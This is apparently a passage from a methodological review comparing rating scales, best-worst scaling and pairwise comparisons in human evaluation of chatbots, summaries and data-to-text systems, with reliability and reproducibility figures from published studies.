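The reference may help by giving raters a common standard. The averages could then be higher because a typical Reddit reply is easier to match than the perfect reply raters would otherwise imagine.

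The reference could also add differences in scores that have nothing to do with the systems. Each conversation had its own human reply, always worth 100. All three responses would look better beside a poor reply than beside a witty one. Raters could agree on these differences, which would raise the ICC without helping anyone rank the systems.

Without a reference, raters agreed reasonably well on coherence when they judged it on the same screen as readability (0.76), but hardly at all when they judged it on its own screen (0.15). Perhaps readability influenced both answers on the shared screen, so that some of the 0.76 was agreement about readability. With 18 people in each group, a few erratic raters could also have caused the difference.

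Santhanam and colleagues acknowledge that they always showed the number and the human reply together, so they can't tell which had the effect. The earlier experiment offers a hint, because both of its versions of magnitude estimation showed the human reply. When the number varied, consistency fell from 0.95 to 0.83 for readability and from 0.92 to 0.81 for coherence. So the constant 100 seems to improve consistency, perhaps only because it is easier to work with than a changing value.

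The study recommends magnitude estimation for future work, partly because 42 of its 77 participants preferred it to a Likert-type scale. That is only slightly more than half, and none of them used a Likert-type scale in the experiment. The results support showing participants a reference more than they support letting them choose any number, since all of them could choose any number and agreement still varied from 0.15 to 0.92.

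### The same scale with different guidelines

Raters may also disagree because they understand a criterion differently. For *Common Law Annotations* (2023), Lee, DeLucia and colleagues asked six pairs of researchers to write guidelines for rating chatbot responses on a five-point scale. All the pairs started from the same one-sentence definitions of appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness. The responses came from eight models of the time, including GPT-3.

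Two of the pairs told raters in their guidelines to judge humanlikeness from the response alone, and two others told them to consider the conversation as well. A chatbot that repeats the user's message word for word can therefore score high under the first kind of guideline and low under the second.

Crowdworkers then applied the guidelines to 400 responses. For four of the six sets, Lee and colleagues report these averages of Cohen's kappa:

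| | Workers with the same guidelines | Workers with different guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Information content | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Humanlikeness | 0.37 | 0.22 |

Researchers wrote the other two sets of guidelines after rating and discussing the same responses repeatedly until their kappa reached 0.7. This did not help the crowdworkers much. Those who used these guidelines reached only 0.09 and 0.20 on information content. Researchers who have talked until they agree may share an understanding that is missing from the written instructions.

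Lee and colleagues used only one scale, so their figures can't show whether guidelines matter more than the method. But two studies that both rate "humanlikeness" from 1 to 5 may be measuring different things, and switching to magnitude estimation or best-worst scaling would not fix that.

### Comparing whole conversations

Raters need to see a longer conversation to catch repetition and contradiction, because responses that are each good on their own can still be annoying if they all say the same thing. Best-worst scaling is impractical for longer conversations because raters would have to compare four at a time. The main alternative to rating has been pairwise comparison.

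*ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019) introduced a procedure of the same name, in which a rater reads two conversations side by side, each between a person and a different chatbot. The rater must then choose one of the two chatbots in answer to a question such as "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?"

The researchers first tested 13 wordings of their questions on conversation pairs in which one speaker was clearly better. For interestingness, agreement ranged from 70% to 87% depending on the wording. Only about 20 people judged each version, so one changed answer would move the figure by five points, but chance probably doesn't explain the whole 17-point gap.

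They then compared their results with Likert-type ratings from earlier papers. For one question they also tried self-chats, in which a chatbot plays both sides of the conversation, so no person has to talk to it. The table counts the pairs that differed significantly. In the PersonaChat task, two speakers with invented characters get to know each other, and in Wizard of Wikipedia, two speakers discuss a topic in depth.

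| Task and question | Pairs with known ratings | Likert-type | ACUTE-Eval, chats with people | ACUTE-Eval, self-chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaChat, engagingness | 9 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| PersonaChat, interestingness | 3 | 2 | 3 | |
| PersonaChat, humanness | 3 | 2 | 3 | |
| Wizard of Wikipedia, engagingness | 10 | 6 | 8 | |

Li and colleagues conclude that their method can be more sensitive. This holds for three of the four rows, but in the first row, comparisons of conversations between people and chatbots detected fewer differences than ratings did. The methods also differed in more than answer format, because the ratings came from people who had just talked to the chatbot and the comparisons came from people reading someone else's conversation.

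The nine out of nine result for self-chats needs some caution, because one model, from the company Hugging Face, deteriorated quickly when it talked to itself. It won 55% of its comparisons against a simple baseline when people had chatted with both, but only 26% in self-chats. Such a result can be highly statistically significant and still mislead a developer, because users don't experience the chatbot talking to itself. Self-chats ranked the other chatbots in the same order as chats with people did.

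The laboratory that developed ACUTE-Eval adopted it for later work. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020), which introduced the BlenderBot chatbots, used it as the main human evaluation and saved money by using self-chats for early design decisions.

### One chatbot or two, each response or the whole conversation

Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, separated two choices that earlier studies had mixed together. Raters judged either one chatbot or two, after every response or once for the whole conversation. Each speaker took six turns per conversation.

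Smith and colleagues compared the main version of BlenderBot with three alternatives: one that could give shorter responses, a much smaller model, and a model without the final training on dialogue. They expected the main version to win each time. The table shows how often it did on the question of which chatbot people would prefer for a long conversation. For the single-chatbot methods, the researchers calculated win rates by comparing randomly drawn scores for the two chatbots.

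| | Against shorter responses | Against the smaller model | Against no dialogue training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chatbot, each response | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| One chatbot, whole conversation (1 to 5) | 58% | 60% | 71% |
| Two chatbots, each response | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Two chatbots, whole conversations with people | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Two chatbots, whole self-chats | 82% | 55% | 66% |

No method worked best in every case. Comparing responses one at a time worked best against the model without dialogue training, whose responses often made little sense in context, which a person notices at once during a conversation. Against the smaller model, ordinary ratings did slightly better than comparisons, but all the win rates were close to 50%.

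The 93% comes from a favourable way of counting, however. Smith and colleagues ignored the first response and counted each conversation as a single win for whichever chatbot won more of the remaining turns. Over all the separate choices, the rate was 80%, which still beats the other methods, but by much less. Counting whole conversations also made the results less stable. When the researchers divided the data into blocks of 45 minutes' work, the standard deviation of the win rate between blocks was 13 to 24 points when they counted whole conversations and 8 to 11 points when they didn't.

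In the first column, comparisons favoured the longer responses by a wide margin, but people who talked to one chatbot at a time rated the two versions almost equally, at 4.19 and 4.02 out of 5 after the conversation. Smith and colleagues suggest that seeing the responses side by side makes the difference in length more obvious. If longer responses are better, the comparisons were more sensitive than the single-chatbot ratings. But most users talk to one chatbot at a time, so the comparisons may have exaggerated a difference that hardly matters in use. The single-chatbot raters did find 44% of the longer responses interesting, against 35% of the shorter ones, so the side-by-side display doesn't fully explain the difference.

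Ratings of single chatbots depended heavily on the day of collection, so the researchers had to test all four chatbots at the same time. A new chatbot's average of 4.1 would therefore be weak evidence that it was better than one that averaged 4.0 in an earlier month. Ratings of later responses were also more closely related to the final score than ratings of earlier ones, which suggests that people partly forget how a conversation began.

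### Ratings, comparisons and behaviour labels

Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, got much worse results from comparisons. They collected 400 conversations of about 30 messages each between students and four chatbots. Other raters then judged the conversations in four ways. In the first three, they used eight criteria, such as relevance and overall quality, to rate each response from 1 to 5, rate the whole conversation from 1 to 5, or compare two conversations. The fourth, ABC-Eval, asks yes-or-no questions about the chatbot's behaviour in each response, such as whether it ignored what the user just said.

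Four chatbots make six pairs, so eight criteria allow 48 comparisons between chatbots. Adding up the published counts at the 5% significance level gives these totals:

| Method | Significant differences | Median time, in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating each response | 26 of 48 | 19.9 per conversation |
| Rating the whole conversation | 18 of 48 | 2.8 per conversation |
| Comparing two conversations | 6 of 48 | 4.4 per pair |
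| Labelling 16 behaviours | 53 of 96 | 25.6 per conversation |

Chance alone would produce two or three significant results out of 48, so the six from comparisons are not impressive. With only 32 comparisons for each pair of chatbots, though, a chatbot had to win at least 23, or 72%, for the difference to be significant. Most of BlenderBot's whole-conversation win rates in the previous table would have fallen short. Unlike ratings, comparisons also don't record how much better one conversation is than the other.

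The length of the conversations may explain why Li and colleagues had more success. Their raters read two short chats and answered one question. Here, a rater had to remember about 60 messages and answer eight questions. The median time works out at just over two minutes per conversation, less than people spent when rating one conversation alone, so the raters may have skimmed. No one has tested this explanation on these data.

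Agreement between raters was also mostly higher for behaviour labels than for ratings or comparisons. The labels for empathy, relevance and consistency predicted the students' own opinions of their conversations better than the matching ratings, and comparisons predicted them worst. However, Finch and colleagues trained raters for the labelling tasks and admitted only those who passed, and they describe no such training for the other methods. Some of the higher agreement may come from the training rather than the yes-or-no questions.

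A label is also useless if the behaviour hardly ever occurs. The label for insulting or hateful responses separated none of the six pairs, because these chatbots almost never gave such responses, but they contradicted common sense in about 15 to 20% of their responses and ignored the user in about 10%. A much stronger chatbot will make these mistakes less often, so labels that worked well on systems from 2021 may separate few systems in 2026.

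For overall quality, Finch and colleagues consider a single rating of the whole conversation probably the most cost-effective method. They recommend adding behaviour labels to find out what is wrong with a chatbot. This advice seems sensible, though in their test the overall rating distinguished the chatbots in only one of six pairs.

### Do different groups of raters reach the same verdict?

Finch, Finch and Choi (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*, returned to the same conversations to compare four groups of raters: the students who had held them, other students, experienced crowdworkers and three chatbot developers. Each group both rated conversations and compared pairs of them.

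Different groups rarely agreed about individual conversations. Krippendorff's alpha, averaged over all criteria and pairs of groups, was 0.22 for ratings and 0.26 for comparisons, so neither method has a real advantage in agreement between groups.

The groups agreed more closely on the differences between chatbots, and here ratings did better. The researchers measured each difference as an effect size, which for ratings is the gap between two chatbots' averages divided by the standard deviation. When the developers were excluded, effect sizes from ratings rarely differed by more than 0.2 between groups. With 100 conversations per chatbot, chance alone would produce differences of about 0.15, so the groups agreed about as well as the amount of data allowed.

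Comparisons varied more from group to group than ratings did. Finch and colleagues therefore recommend ratings, but they had to use a different effect size for comparisons, based on the share of wins, and the two effect sizes are only roughly equivalent. With both methods, the developers saw larger differences between chatbots than anyone else did. This makes them a poor substitute for ordinary users, even though their judgements of single conversations often matched other people's.

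### Sliders after a live conversation

Continuous scales can also work for whole conversations. In *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers chat with a system and then rate seven statements, such as "The conversation with the chatbot was interesting," on a slider from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree." The researchers standardised each worker's scores and averaged the seven answers. Combining several statements is closer to Likert's original method than most of what language researchers call a Likert scale.

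They also removed careless workers without needing any correct answers. Each worker talked to five real systems and one that gave random, garbled responses. Anyone whose scores for the bad system were not significantly lower failed the check. In the first run, 30% of workers failed, and 44% failed when the researchers repeated the experiment.

The ten systems' overall scores correlated at 0.969 between the two runs, even though workers chose their own topics. This is a strong result, but it doesn't show that the slider was responsible, because Ji and colleagues did not try a scale with fewer points. Standardising scores, combining seven statements and removing careless workers would probably help on a five-point scale too.

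Despite the correlation of 0.969, the two runs disagreed about some pairs of systems. At the 5% level, they led to the same conclusion for 82% of pairs, so the conclusion changed for about eight of the 45. The systems ranged from older neural networks to much better ones, which raises the correlation. Two versions of the same chatbot are harder to tell apart, so a developer comparing them is more likely to reach a different conclusion on a second run.

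## Does best-worst scaling beat Likert rating for summaries and data reports?

A news summary is often only one to three sentences long, so raters can compare four or five without much trouble. Two studies from 2021 tested whether raters should compare summaries or rate them. Their results seem to conflict when summaries are similar in quality. One found that forcing raters to choose helps, while the other found that it can hurt.

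### Factual consistency in two news datasets

Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, studied whether the facts in a summary match the article. For example, a summary that places a robbery in London when the article says Leeds is factually inconsistent, even if it is well written.

The study used 100 articles from each of two datasets, CNN/DailyMail and XSum. CNN/DailyMail summaries typically have three sentences, while XSum summaries compress the whole article into one. Systems trained on XSum often make up facts. Four neural systems of the time (BART, PEGASUS, ProphetNet and BERTSUM) summarised every article.

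Each crowdworker read five articles with four summaries per article, and three workers judged each summary. Some rated each summary from 1 to 5, and others picked the most and least consistent of the four. About 350 people took part, including those who tried two modified methods.

In the table, Krippendorff's alpha measures how much annotators agree about individual summaries. Split-half reliability is the correlation between the *systems'* average scores in two halves of the data, whereas Kiritchenko and Mohammad correlated the scores of individual terms.

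| | CNN/DailyMail, alpha | CNN/DailyMail, split-half | XSum, alpha | XSum, split-half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, five points | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| Best-worst scaling | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Rating, ten points | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Best-worst scaling with "value learning" | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

Best-worst scaling was far more reliable than five-point ratings on CNN/DailyMail, but the two were about equal on XSum.

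The likely reason is that the systems differed much less on CNN/DailyMail than on XSum. On CNN/DailyMail, most ratings were 4 or 5, and the systems' averages ranged only from 3.86 to 4.02. With gaps that small, a little noise can change the order. On XSum, the averages ranged from 2.79 to 3.43, and the variance between systems was about 15 times as large.

Most of that variance came from BERTSUM, which averaged 2.79 on XSum. The other three systems averaged between 3.29 and 3.43, no further apart than the systems on CNN/DailyMail. When one of four systems scores far below the rest, two halves of the data will correlate strongly even if they disagree about the other three. So the 0.93 shows that raters could reliably spot a weak system, but it is little evidence that they could rank the good ones.

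On CNN/DailyMail, best-worst scaling separated the systems more clearly than ratings did. BART led the next system by about a third of a standard deviation with best-worst scaling and by only an eighth with ratings. Both methods showed the summaries together under their article, so the side-by-side display can't explain the gain. Tang and colleagues suggest that the forced choice explains it, because a worker who would rate two summaries 5 has to look for a difference between them.

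The difference they find may not be in factual consistency, though. If workers chose the better-written of two accurate summaries, the halves would agree that BART was best because of its writing. The study can't rule this out because it did not compare the scores with a careful count of errors.

### How often workers disagreed

Tang and colleagues also found that the workers gave different answers on 75% of CNN/DailyMail summaries with best-worst scaling and 88% with five-point ratings. However, best-worst scaling only allows a summary to be best, worst or neither, so random answers match more often than they would on a five-point scale. Three workers choosing at random would disagree on about 84% of summaries with best-worst scaling, and on about 96% with ratings if they used all five points equally. Disagreement was therefore 10 points below chance with best-worst scaling and 8 points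 below with ratings. On XSum the advantage of best-worst scaling was larger, at 14 points against 4.

Workers who rated the same summaries again a week later changed their ratings by 0.92 points on average. That is a large change on a five-point scale, where two unrelated ratings with the same spread would differ by about 1.1 to 1.5 points. The study doesn't report a comparable figure for best-worst scaling, so it doesn't show which method makes individuals more consistent.

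### A longer scale and "value learning"

Extending the rating scale to ten points raised split-half reliability only slightly, from 0.46 to 0.51 on CNN/DailyMail and from 0.93 to 0.95 on XSum. With four systems, gains of that size could easily be chance. With either scale, the standard deviation of the scores was about a quarter of the scale's length on CNN/DailyMail and a third on XSum. These figures don't support Tang and colleagues' argument that the longer scale moved scores towards the extremes.

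Their other modification, value learning, adds one question to best-worst scaling:

1. The worker picks the most consistent summary.
2. The worker picks the least consistent one.
3. The worker rates the difference between these two on a three-point scale.
4. The researchers add up the picks, giving more weight to those with a larger difference.

Despite the name, this is not the scoring method that Hollis recommended, which needs no extra question.

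The paper does not give the exact weights, but suppose that each pick counts for one, two or three points:

| | Best | Worst | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 1 | summary by system A | summary by system D | 3 |
| Article 2 | summary by system D | summary by system A | 1 |

Plain counting gives systems A and D a score of zero each, because each was picked once as best and once as worst. With weights, A scores 3 − 1 = 2 and D scores 1 − 3 = −2. The weighted result seems fairer, because the worker saw a large gap between the summaries of article 1 and hardly any between those of article 2.

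Value learning had the highest alpha on both datasets and the highest split-half reliability on CNN/DailyMail. One advantage is that an arbitrary choice between two nearly equal summaries counts for less. But it brings back a small rating scale, so one worker may give a 3 where another would give a 2.

### Coherence and repetition

Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, compared seven-point ratings with full rankings. They used 100 CNN/DailyMail articles with five summaries each, four from neural systems and one written by a person. Raters judged coherence and repetition, which don't require the article, so they saw only the summaries.

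Each combination of method and criterion had 60 raters recruited online. Each rater judged the summaries of five articles, and three raters judged each summary. Raters using the rating scale saw the summaries one at a time in random order. The others saw all five summaries of an article together and ranked them from best to worst, without ties.

| | Alpha | Split-half reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence, rating | 0.22 | 0.96 |
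| Coherence, ranking | 0.43 | 0.98 |
| Repetition, rating | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| Repetition, ranking | 0.18 | 0.91 |

Ranking was more reliable for coherence, and rating was more reliable for repetition. The two methods differ more in alpha than in split-half reliability. However, some annotators score more harshly than others, which lowers alpha only for ratings. This and the side-by-side display may each account for some of ranking's lead on coherence.

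On coherence, ratings and rankings each separated nine of the ten pairs of sources and put BART first, well ahead of the human-written summaries. On repetition, the published groupings imply that ratings separated seven pairs and rankings five.

To compare the methods on time, Steen and Markert drew random samples of the data, added up how long raters had spent on them, and checked how well the resulting scores matched those from the full study. For coherence, ranking came closer to the full study's scores for the same amount of rater time. For repetition, rating did better at first, but ranking caught up with more data because raters ranked faster than they rated.

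### When there is nothing to choose between

Most summaries in the study repeated nothing, and most repetition ratings were 7. Some raters said they found these summaries hard to rank.

Suppose five systems summarise an article about a bridge closure. Four of the summaries contain no repetition, and the fifth mentions twice that the bridge closes in May. Two raters see this in exactly the same way:

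| Summary | Rating, rater 1 | Rating, rater 2 | Rank, rater 1 | Rank, rater 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 7 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| E | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

Their ratings agree perfectly, but their ranks correlate at only 0.2. If raters always put E last and order the other four at random, the correlation averages 0.5. Best-worst scaling requires fewer arbitrary choices, because the raters agree on the worst summary and have to guess only the best. With scores of 1, 0 and −1, the average correlation is about 0.63.

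When raters choose at random between tied summaries, they add noise that tends to even out over many articles. Ties do more damage when raters share a habit for breaking them. For example, if raters pick the shortest summary, the system with the shortest summaries will seem the least repetitive.

This helps explain why the two studies disagree. Tang and colleagues recommend best-worst scaling when summaries are similar in quality, and Steen and Markert tentatively recommend rating, but "similar" means different things in the two cases. A summary can get an article slightly wrong in many ways, so two summaries that both deserve a 4 or 5 for consistency may still differ, and a forced choice can reveal the difference. Two summaries without any repetition, however, are equal on that criterion.

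The systems also differed more in the repetition study. Their average ratings ranged from 4.88 to 6.14 on a seven-point scale, because some repeated themselves more often than others. Ratings could therefore rank the systems reliably even though most individual summaries were tied. On CNN/DailyMail in the other study, the systems were almost tied, which made them harder to rank reliably.

Differences in how the studies measured reliability matter less. Tang and colleagues took both of their coefficients from Steen and Markert, whose split halves shared no raters or articles. But a correlation over four or five systems depends heavily on whether one system scores far above or below the rest, so the figures can't be compared between the studies.

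Neither study tested long summaries, but the raters who checked facts had to read a whole article first. That reading takes the same effort with either method, so any time saved by ranking is a smaller share of the total.

Criteria that describe a fault, such as repetition or bad grammar, produce more ties as systems improve. Steen and Markert already left out fluency because many systems wrote too fluently to tell apart. Ties are probably common on several of the older criteria for 2026 systems, and where they are, a comparison should include a "no difference" option.

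### When a few raters judge everything

Raters differ in taste as well as harshness. One might prefer plain summaries and another detailed ones, and these preferences favour some systems over others. If only three people judge all the summaries, the effect of their tastes can be mistaken for a real difference between systems.

Steen and Markert simulated this with a mixed-effects model, which they fitted to their ratings to estimate how much raters and articles vary. They then used the model to generate artificial ratings for systems that were equally good on average. Each simulated study had 100 articles and three ratings per summary. A test at the 5% level should have found a difference in 5% of the studies. With three raters in total, common tests found one in about 40%. With 60 raters, the error rate was still about three percentage points too high.

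A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose two systems are equally good overall, but raters' preferences between them have a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The gap between the two scores for an article also varies for other reasons, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Three raters judging 100 articles produce 300 gaps. An ordinary t-test treats these as 300 independent pieces of evidence and puts the standard error of the average gap at about 0.09. But the study contains only three people's preferences, so the real standard error is

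√(0.3²/3 + 1.5²/300) = 0.19

The test then shows a significant difference about 37% of the time. With 60 raters judging five articles each, the rate falls to about 7%.

Many published evaluations may have this problem. Steen and Markert surveyed 95 evaluations in papers on summarisation systems from 2017 to 2019. Only 26 fully described who judged what, and in almost all of those, a few people judged every summary.

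Ranking and best-worst scaling don't avoid the problem, because they remove differences in how harshly raters score but not differences in what raters prefer. Researchers can recruit more raters and use a statistical test that accounts for differences between them, or average the scores from each group of raters and treat each average as one independent result.

Steen and Markert also found that one judgement per summary on many articles is better for comparing systems than three judgements per summary on a third as many articles. Repeated judgements average out differences between raters but not between articles. With one judgement per summary, though, researchers can't measure how well raters agree.

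### A basketball evaluation, repeated twice

Reliability within a study doesn't guarantee that a second study will reach the same result. Van Miltenburg, Braggaar and colleagues (2023), in *How reproducible is best-worst scaling for human evaluation?*, repeated Ratish Puduppully and Mirella Lapata's 2021 evaluation of computer systems that write basketball reports from game statistics. Puduppully and Lapata's own system, Macro, planned the order of its paragraphs before writing. They compared it with human writers, a template that fills names and numbers into fixed sentences, and two other neural systems, ED+CC and Hier.

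Both the original study and the repeat study call the method best-worst scaling, but workers saw only two reports at a time. Picking the best and worst of two is a pairwise comparison, so only the scoring came from best-worst scaling. For each of 20 games, three workers judged every pair of reports on grammar, coherence and repetition, giving 1,800 judgements in total. Ties were not allowed.

A second team, Arvan and Parde (2023), repeated the same experiment in *Human Evaluation Reproduction Report for Data-to-text Generation with Macro Planning*. The table shows each source's score averaged over the three criteria, where 100 means the source won every comparison and −100 means it lost every one.

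| | Original | Van Miltenburg and colleagues | Arvan and Parde |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 38.5 | 2.4 | 10.8 |
| Macro | 7.4 | 0.6 | 6.1 |
| Hier | 7.2 | −11.5 | 6.4 |
| ED+CC | −2.6 | −20.1 | −6.9 |
| Template | −50.4 | 28.8 | −16.4 |

In the first repetition, the template went from last place to first on all three criteria, reversing all 12 of its comparisons with other sources. The other four sources mostly kept their order, with 14 of 18 comparisons going the same way as before. But the differences were small, and the only significant one involving Macro was the template's advantage in avoiding repetition.

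Arvan and Parde also found that the template came last, and their scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the original ones. But their workers agreed no more than they would by chance, with an alpha of −0.011, compared with 0.47 in the original study. If every worker had chosen at random, each score on a single criterion would have had a 95% chance of falling within about 13 points of zero. Only three of their 15 scores are outside that range.

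The template scored 43.75 for repetition in the first repeat of the study, which is too high to be the result of random clicking. Van Miltenburg and colleagues do not know what caused this, but they suspect that both their study and the original were too small. Workers may also have understood the question differently, because a template reuses the same sentence pattern without repeating a fact, so it can seem either very repetitive or not repetitive at all.

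The rules for excluding workers complicate the comparison. Anyone who found a template report more coherent than a human one could not take part in later batches, which assumes the answer the study is supposed to test. Arvan and Parde, who ran their experiment second, also excluded everyone the first team had excluded. This left them with fewer workers who liked the template, which may be one reason they confirmed the original result.

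In *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*, Huidrom and Belz (2025) gave the same comparisons to groups of language models to find out which repetition was more believable. The models ranked the human reports first and the template last on every criterion. That supports the original order, though language models may share a preference for varied prose that many basketball fans don't have.

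### Do ratings or comparisons reproduce better?

The basketball repetitions were part of ReproHum, a larger project in which laboratories repeat published human evaluations. *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) and *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) collect the results. The 2025 round was probably the last.

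Belz and colleagues' main measure, CV*, is the standard deviation of the original and repeated scores as a percentage of their mean, with a correction for small samples. A lower CV* is better because it means the scores vary less. In the 2025 report, studies that used comparisons averaged 16.35, against 23.06 for studies that used direct ratings, so Belz and colleagues write that comparisons seem to do better.

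That edge is fragile because it rests on only 11 results for comparisons and 10 for ratings, and the median is lower, and so better, for ratings (18.2 against 20.5). CV* also measures how much scores vary between repetitions, not whether the systems keep their order. The basketball evaluation had values between 20 and 23 even though the worst system came out best in one repetition. An evaluation of questions about children's stories had a worse value, 25.85, although all three sources kept their places and the second group of raters was merely harsher.

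Counting how many pairs of systems stayed in the same order is more useful. The basketball figures come from the two teams' published scores.

| Texts and criterion | Method | Pairs in the original order |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases, meaning (two studies, each repeated twice) | best-worst scores from pairs | 24 of 24 |
| Summaries in another language, informativeness | best and worst of four | 6 of 6 |
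| Basketball reports, three criteria (repeated twice) | best-worst scores from pairs | 42 of 60 |
| Texts written from data, clarity | rating, 1 to 7 | 12 of 15 |
| Scientific definitions, fluency (repeated twice) | rating, 1 to 4 | 6 of 6 |
| Questions about children's stories, readability (repeated twice) | rating, 1 to 5 | 6 of 6 |
| Meeting summaries, informativeness (repeated twice) | rating, 1 to 5 | 30 of 42 |
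| Rewritten sentences, meaning | slider, 0 to 100 | 6 of 15 |

The totals are 72 of 90 pairs (80%) for best-worst scores and 54 of 69 (78%) for ratings on a scale of a few points. Each total includes one repetition that went badly wrong. One team's raters gave the human-written meeting summaries an average of 2.40 out of 5, though the original raters had given them 4.70 and the other team's raters 4.60.

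Only one study in the table used best-worst scaling with sets of four. When it was repeated, the scores differed from the originals by at most 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1. This is a single result with seven raters, but it is the most direct evidence that the method can give stable scores for summaries.

The number of raters may matter more than the method. The repetitions of the paraphrase studies had 120 to 180 raters each, and those of the meeting summaries had four. Belz and colleagues found that studies generally reproduced better when they had more raters or offered few possible answers. No laboratory in the project repeated the same evaluation with both ratings and best-worst scaling, so the results don't separate the effect of the method from the effects of the raters and the texts.

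## Is comparing texts more accurate than scoring them one at a time?

Many researchers believe that people are better at comparing two texts than at scoring one. Most studies can test only whether comparisons are more reliable, but a few recent ones also tested whether they are more valid, using texts whose correct ranking the researchers had set in advance.

### Thurstone's argument

In his work on paired comparisons, Thurstone assumed that a person's impression of the same thing varies from one occasion to the next. Someone comparing two things picks the one that makes the stronger impression at that moment, and this tends to give more consistent results than scoring each one on its own.

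Suppose a rater's impression of train response A averages 6, their impression of response B averages 5, and each varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between the two impressions then averages 1 and has a standard deviation of about 1.41. If the variation follows a bell curve, the rater prefers A about 76% of the time.

Now suppose that one person scores A and another scores B, and that raters' harshness has a standard deviation of 1.5. A gets the higher score only about 65% of the time, because a harsh rater may get A and a lenient one B. Comparing the texts directly avoids this problem because the same person judges both.

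But a rating study also avoids it if every rater scores every system, and A again comes out ahead 76% of the time. In a study like that, comparisons can be more accurate than ratings only if raters' standards drift between texts, if the scale is too coarse to show the difference, or if seeing the texts together helps raters judge them more precisely.

### Turning choices into scores

The usual way to turn pairwise choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. It gives each system a strength θ, and the chance that system i beats system j is

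e^(θ of i) / (e^(θ of i) + e^(θ of j))

This is the logit model for best-worst scaling with only two items in the set. Suppose raters compare three chatbots, 30 times for each pair:

| Pair | Result | Winner's share |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A wins 20, B wins 10 | 67% |
| B and C | B wins 20, C wins 10 | 67% |
| A and C | A wins 24, C wins 6 | 80% |

The strengths 0.69 for A, 0 for B and −0.69 for C reproduce these results exactly. A beats B by odds of two to one and B beats C by the same odds, so the model predicts that A beats C by four to one, or 80% of the time. It would make the same prediction if nobody had compared A with C, so researchers can leave out some pairs.

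The model can't represent circular preferences. If C had beaten A in 20 of their 30 comparisons, every chatbot would have won 30 of its 60, and the model would give all three the same strength, although raters had a clear favourite in every pair. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) used two Llama 3 language models as judges and found similar conflicts, where a judge preferred A to B and B to C but not A to C, in 10.8% of samples with the smaller model and 7.6% with the larger one.

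### Three pairs of experiments

In *Comparing Rating Scales and Preference Judgements in Language Evaluation* (2010), Belz and Kow ran the same evaluations with ratings and with comparisons. For the comparisons, raters saw two texts side by side and moved a pointer towards the better one, moving it further if their preference was stronger.

They did this with Wikipedia introductions, weather forecasts and image descriptions. In the introductions, computer systems had chosen how to refer to people, for example by full name or by pronoun. The forecasts and image descriptions also appear in their later study. For all three, raters judged how clear the text was and how well it read.

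| Texts and criterion | Kendall's W, rating | Kendall's W, comparison | Significant differences, rating | Significant differences, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, clarity | 0.543 | 0.717 | 19 of 45 | 26 of 45 |
| Wikipedia, fluency | 0.760 | 0.725 | 27 of 45 | 24 of 45 |
| Forecasts, clarity | 0.497 | 0.626 | 24 of 55 | 34 of 55 |
| Forecasts, readability | 0.533 | 0.542 | 23 of 55 | 32 of 55 |
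| Images, adequacy (clarity) | 0.471 | 0.573 | 7 of 28 | 19 of 28 |
| Images, fluency | 0.676 | 0.654 | 15 of 28 | 22 of 28 |

Raters agreed more on clarity when they compared texts, in all three cases. For fluency and readability, agreement hardly changed.

The comparative versions had 2.5 times as many trials for the forecasts (1,210 against 484) and 3.5 times as many for the images (3,136 against 896). More data makes the same difference easier to detect, so the counts of significant differences are weaker evidence than they look.

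The F-ratios can be roughly corrected for the difference in the number of trials, because the amount by which an F-ratio exceeds 1 grows in proportion to the amount of data. With as many trials as the rating version, the comparisons of image descriptions would have had F-ratios of about 14 for adequacy and 26 for fluency, against 6.4 and 17.2 for the ratings. Comparisons therefore still do clearly better, though each one requires reading two descriptions. For the forecasts, comparisons are no better than ratings after the same correction.

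The Wikipedia experiments are the fairest test in this respect, with 300 trials and ten raters in each version. Clarity improved a good deal, and raters were also more consistent with themselves (their average W for repeated judgements rose from 0.53 to 0.69). But the comparative version also showed each system's text next to the human original and marked references to people in yellow where the two texts matched and in orange where they differed. Raters who scored one text at a time had no such help, so some of the gain in clarity may come from the colours.

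### Was it the comparison or the slider?

Belz and Kow conclude that the comparison, rather than the continuous scale, made the difference. Only the image experiments can test this directly, because they used sliders in both versions. For the Wikipedia texts and the forecasts, raters switched from a few fixed points to a slider when they switched from rating one text to comparing two.

Raters differed widely in the image ratings. For adequacy, the F-ratio was 13.1 when Belz and Kow grouped scores by rater and 6.4 when they grouped them by system. With comparisons, the F-ratio for raters fell to 1.3, which was not significant. Belz and Kow take this as a sign that comparison removes unwanted variation. It does, but a comparison, like a ranking, can't reflect how harsh a rater is overall, so the drop doesn't show that anyone judged more carefully.

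Agreement between raters is better evidence. The image ratings had 8 raters and the comparisons had 28, so comparing the two values of W requires converting each to the average rank correlation between two raters, (mW − 1) / (m − 1) for m raters. Belz and Kow's later study reports two more results for the same image task.

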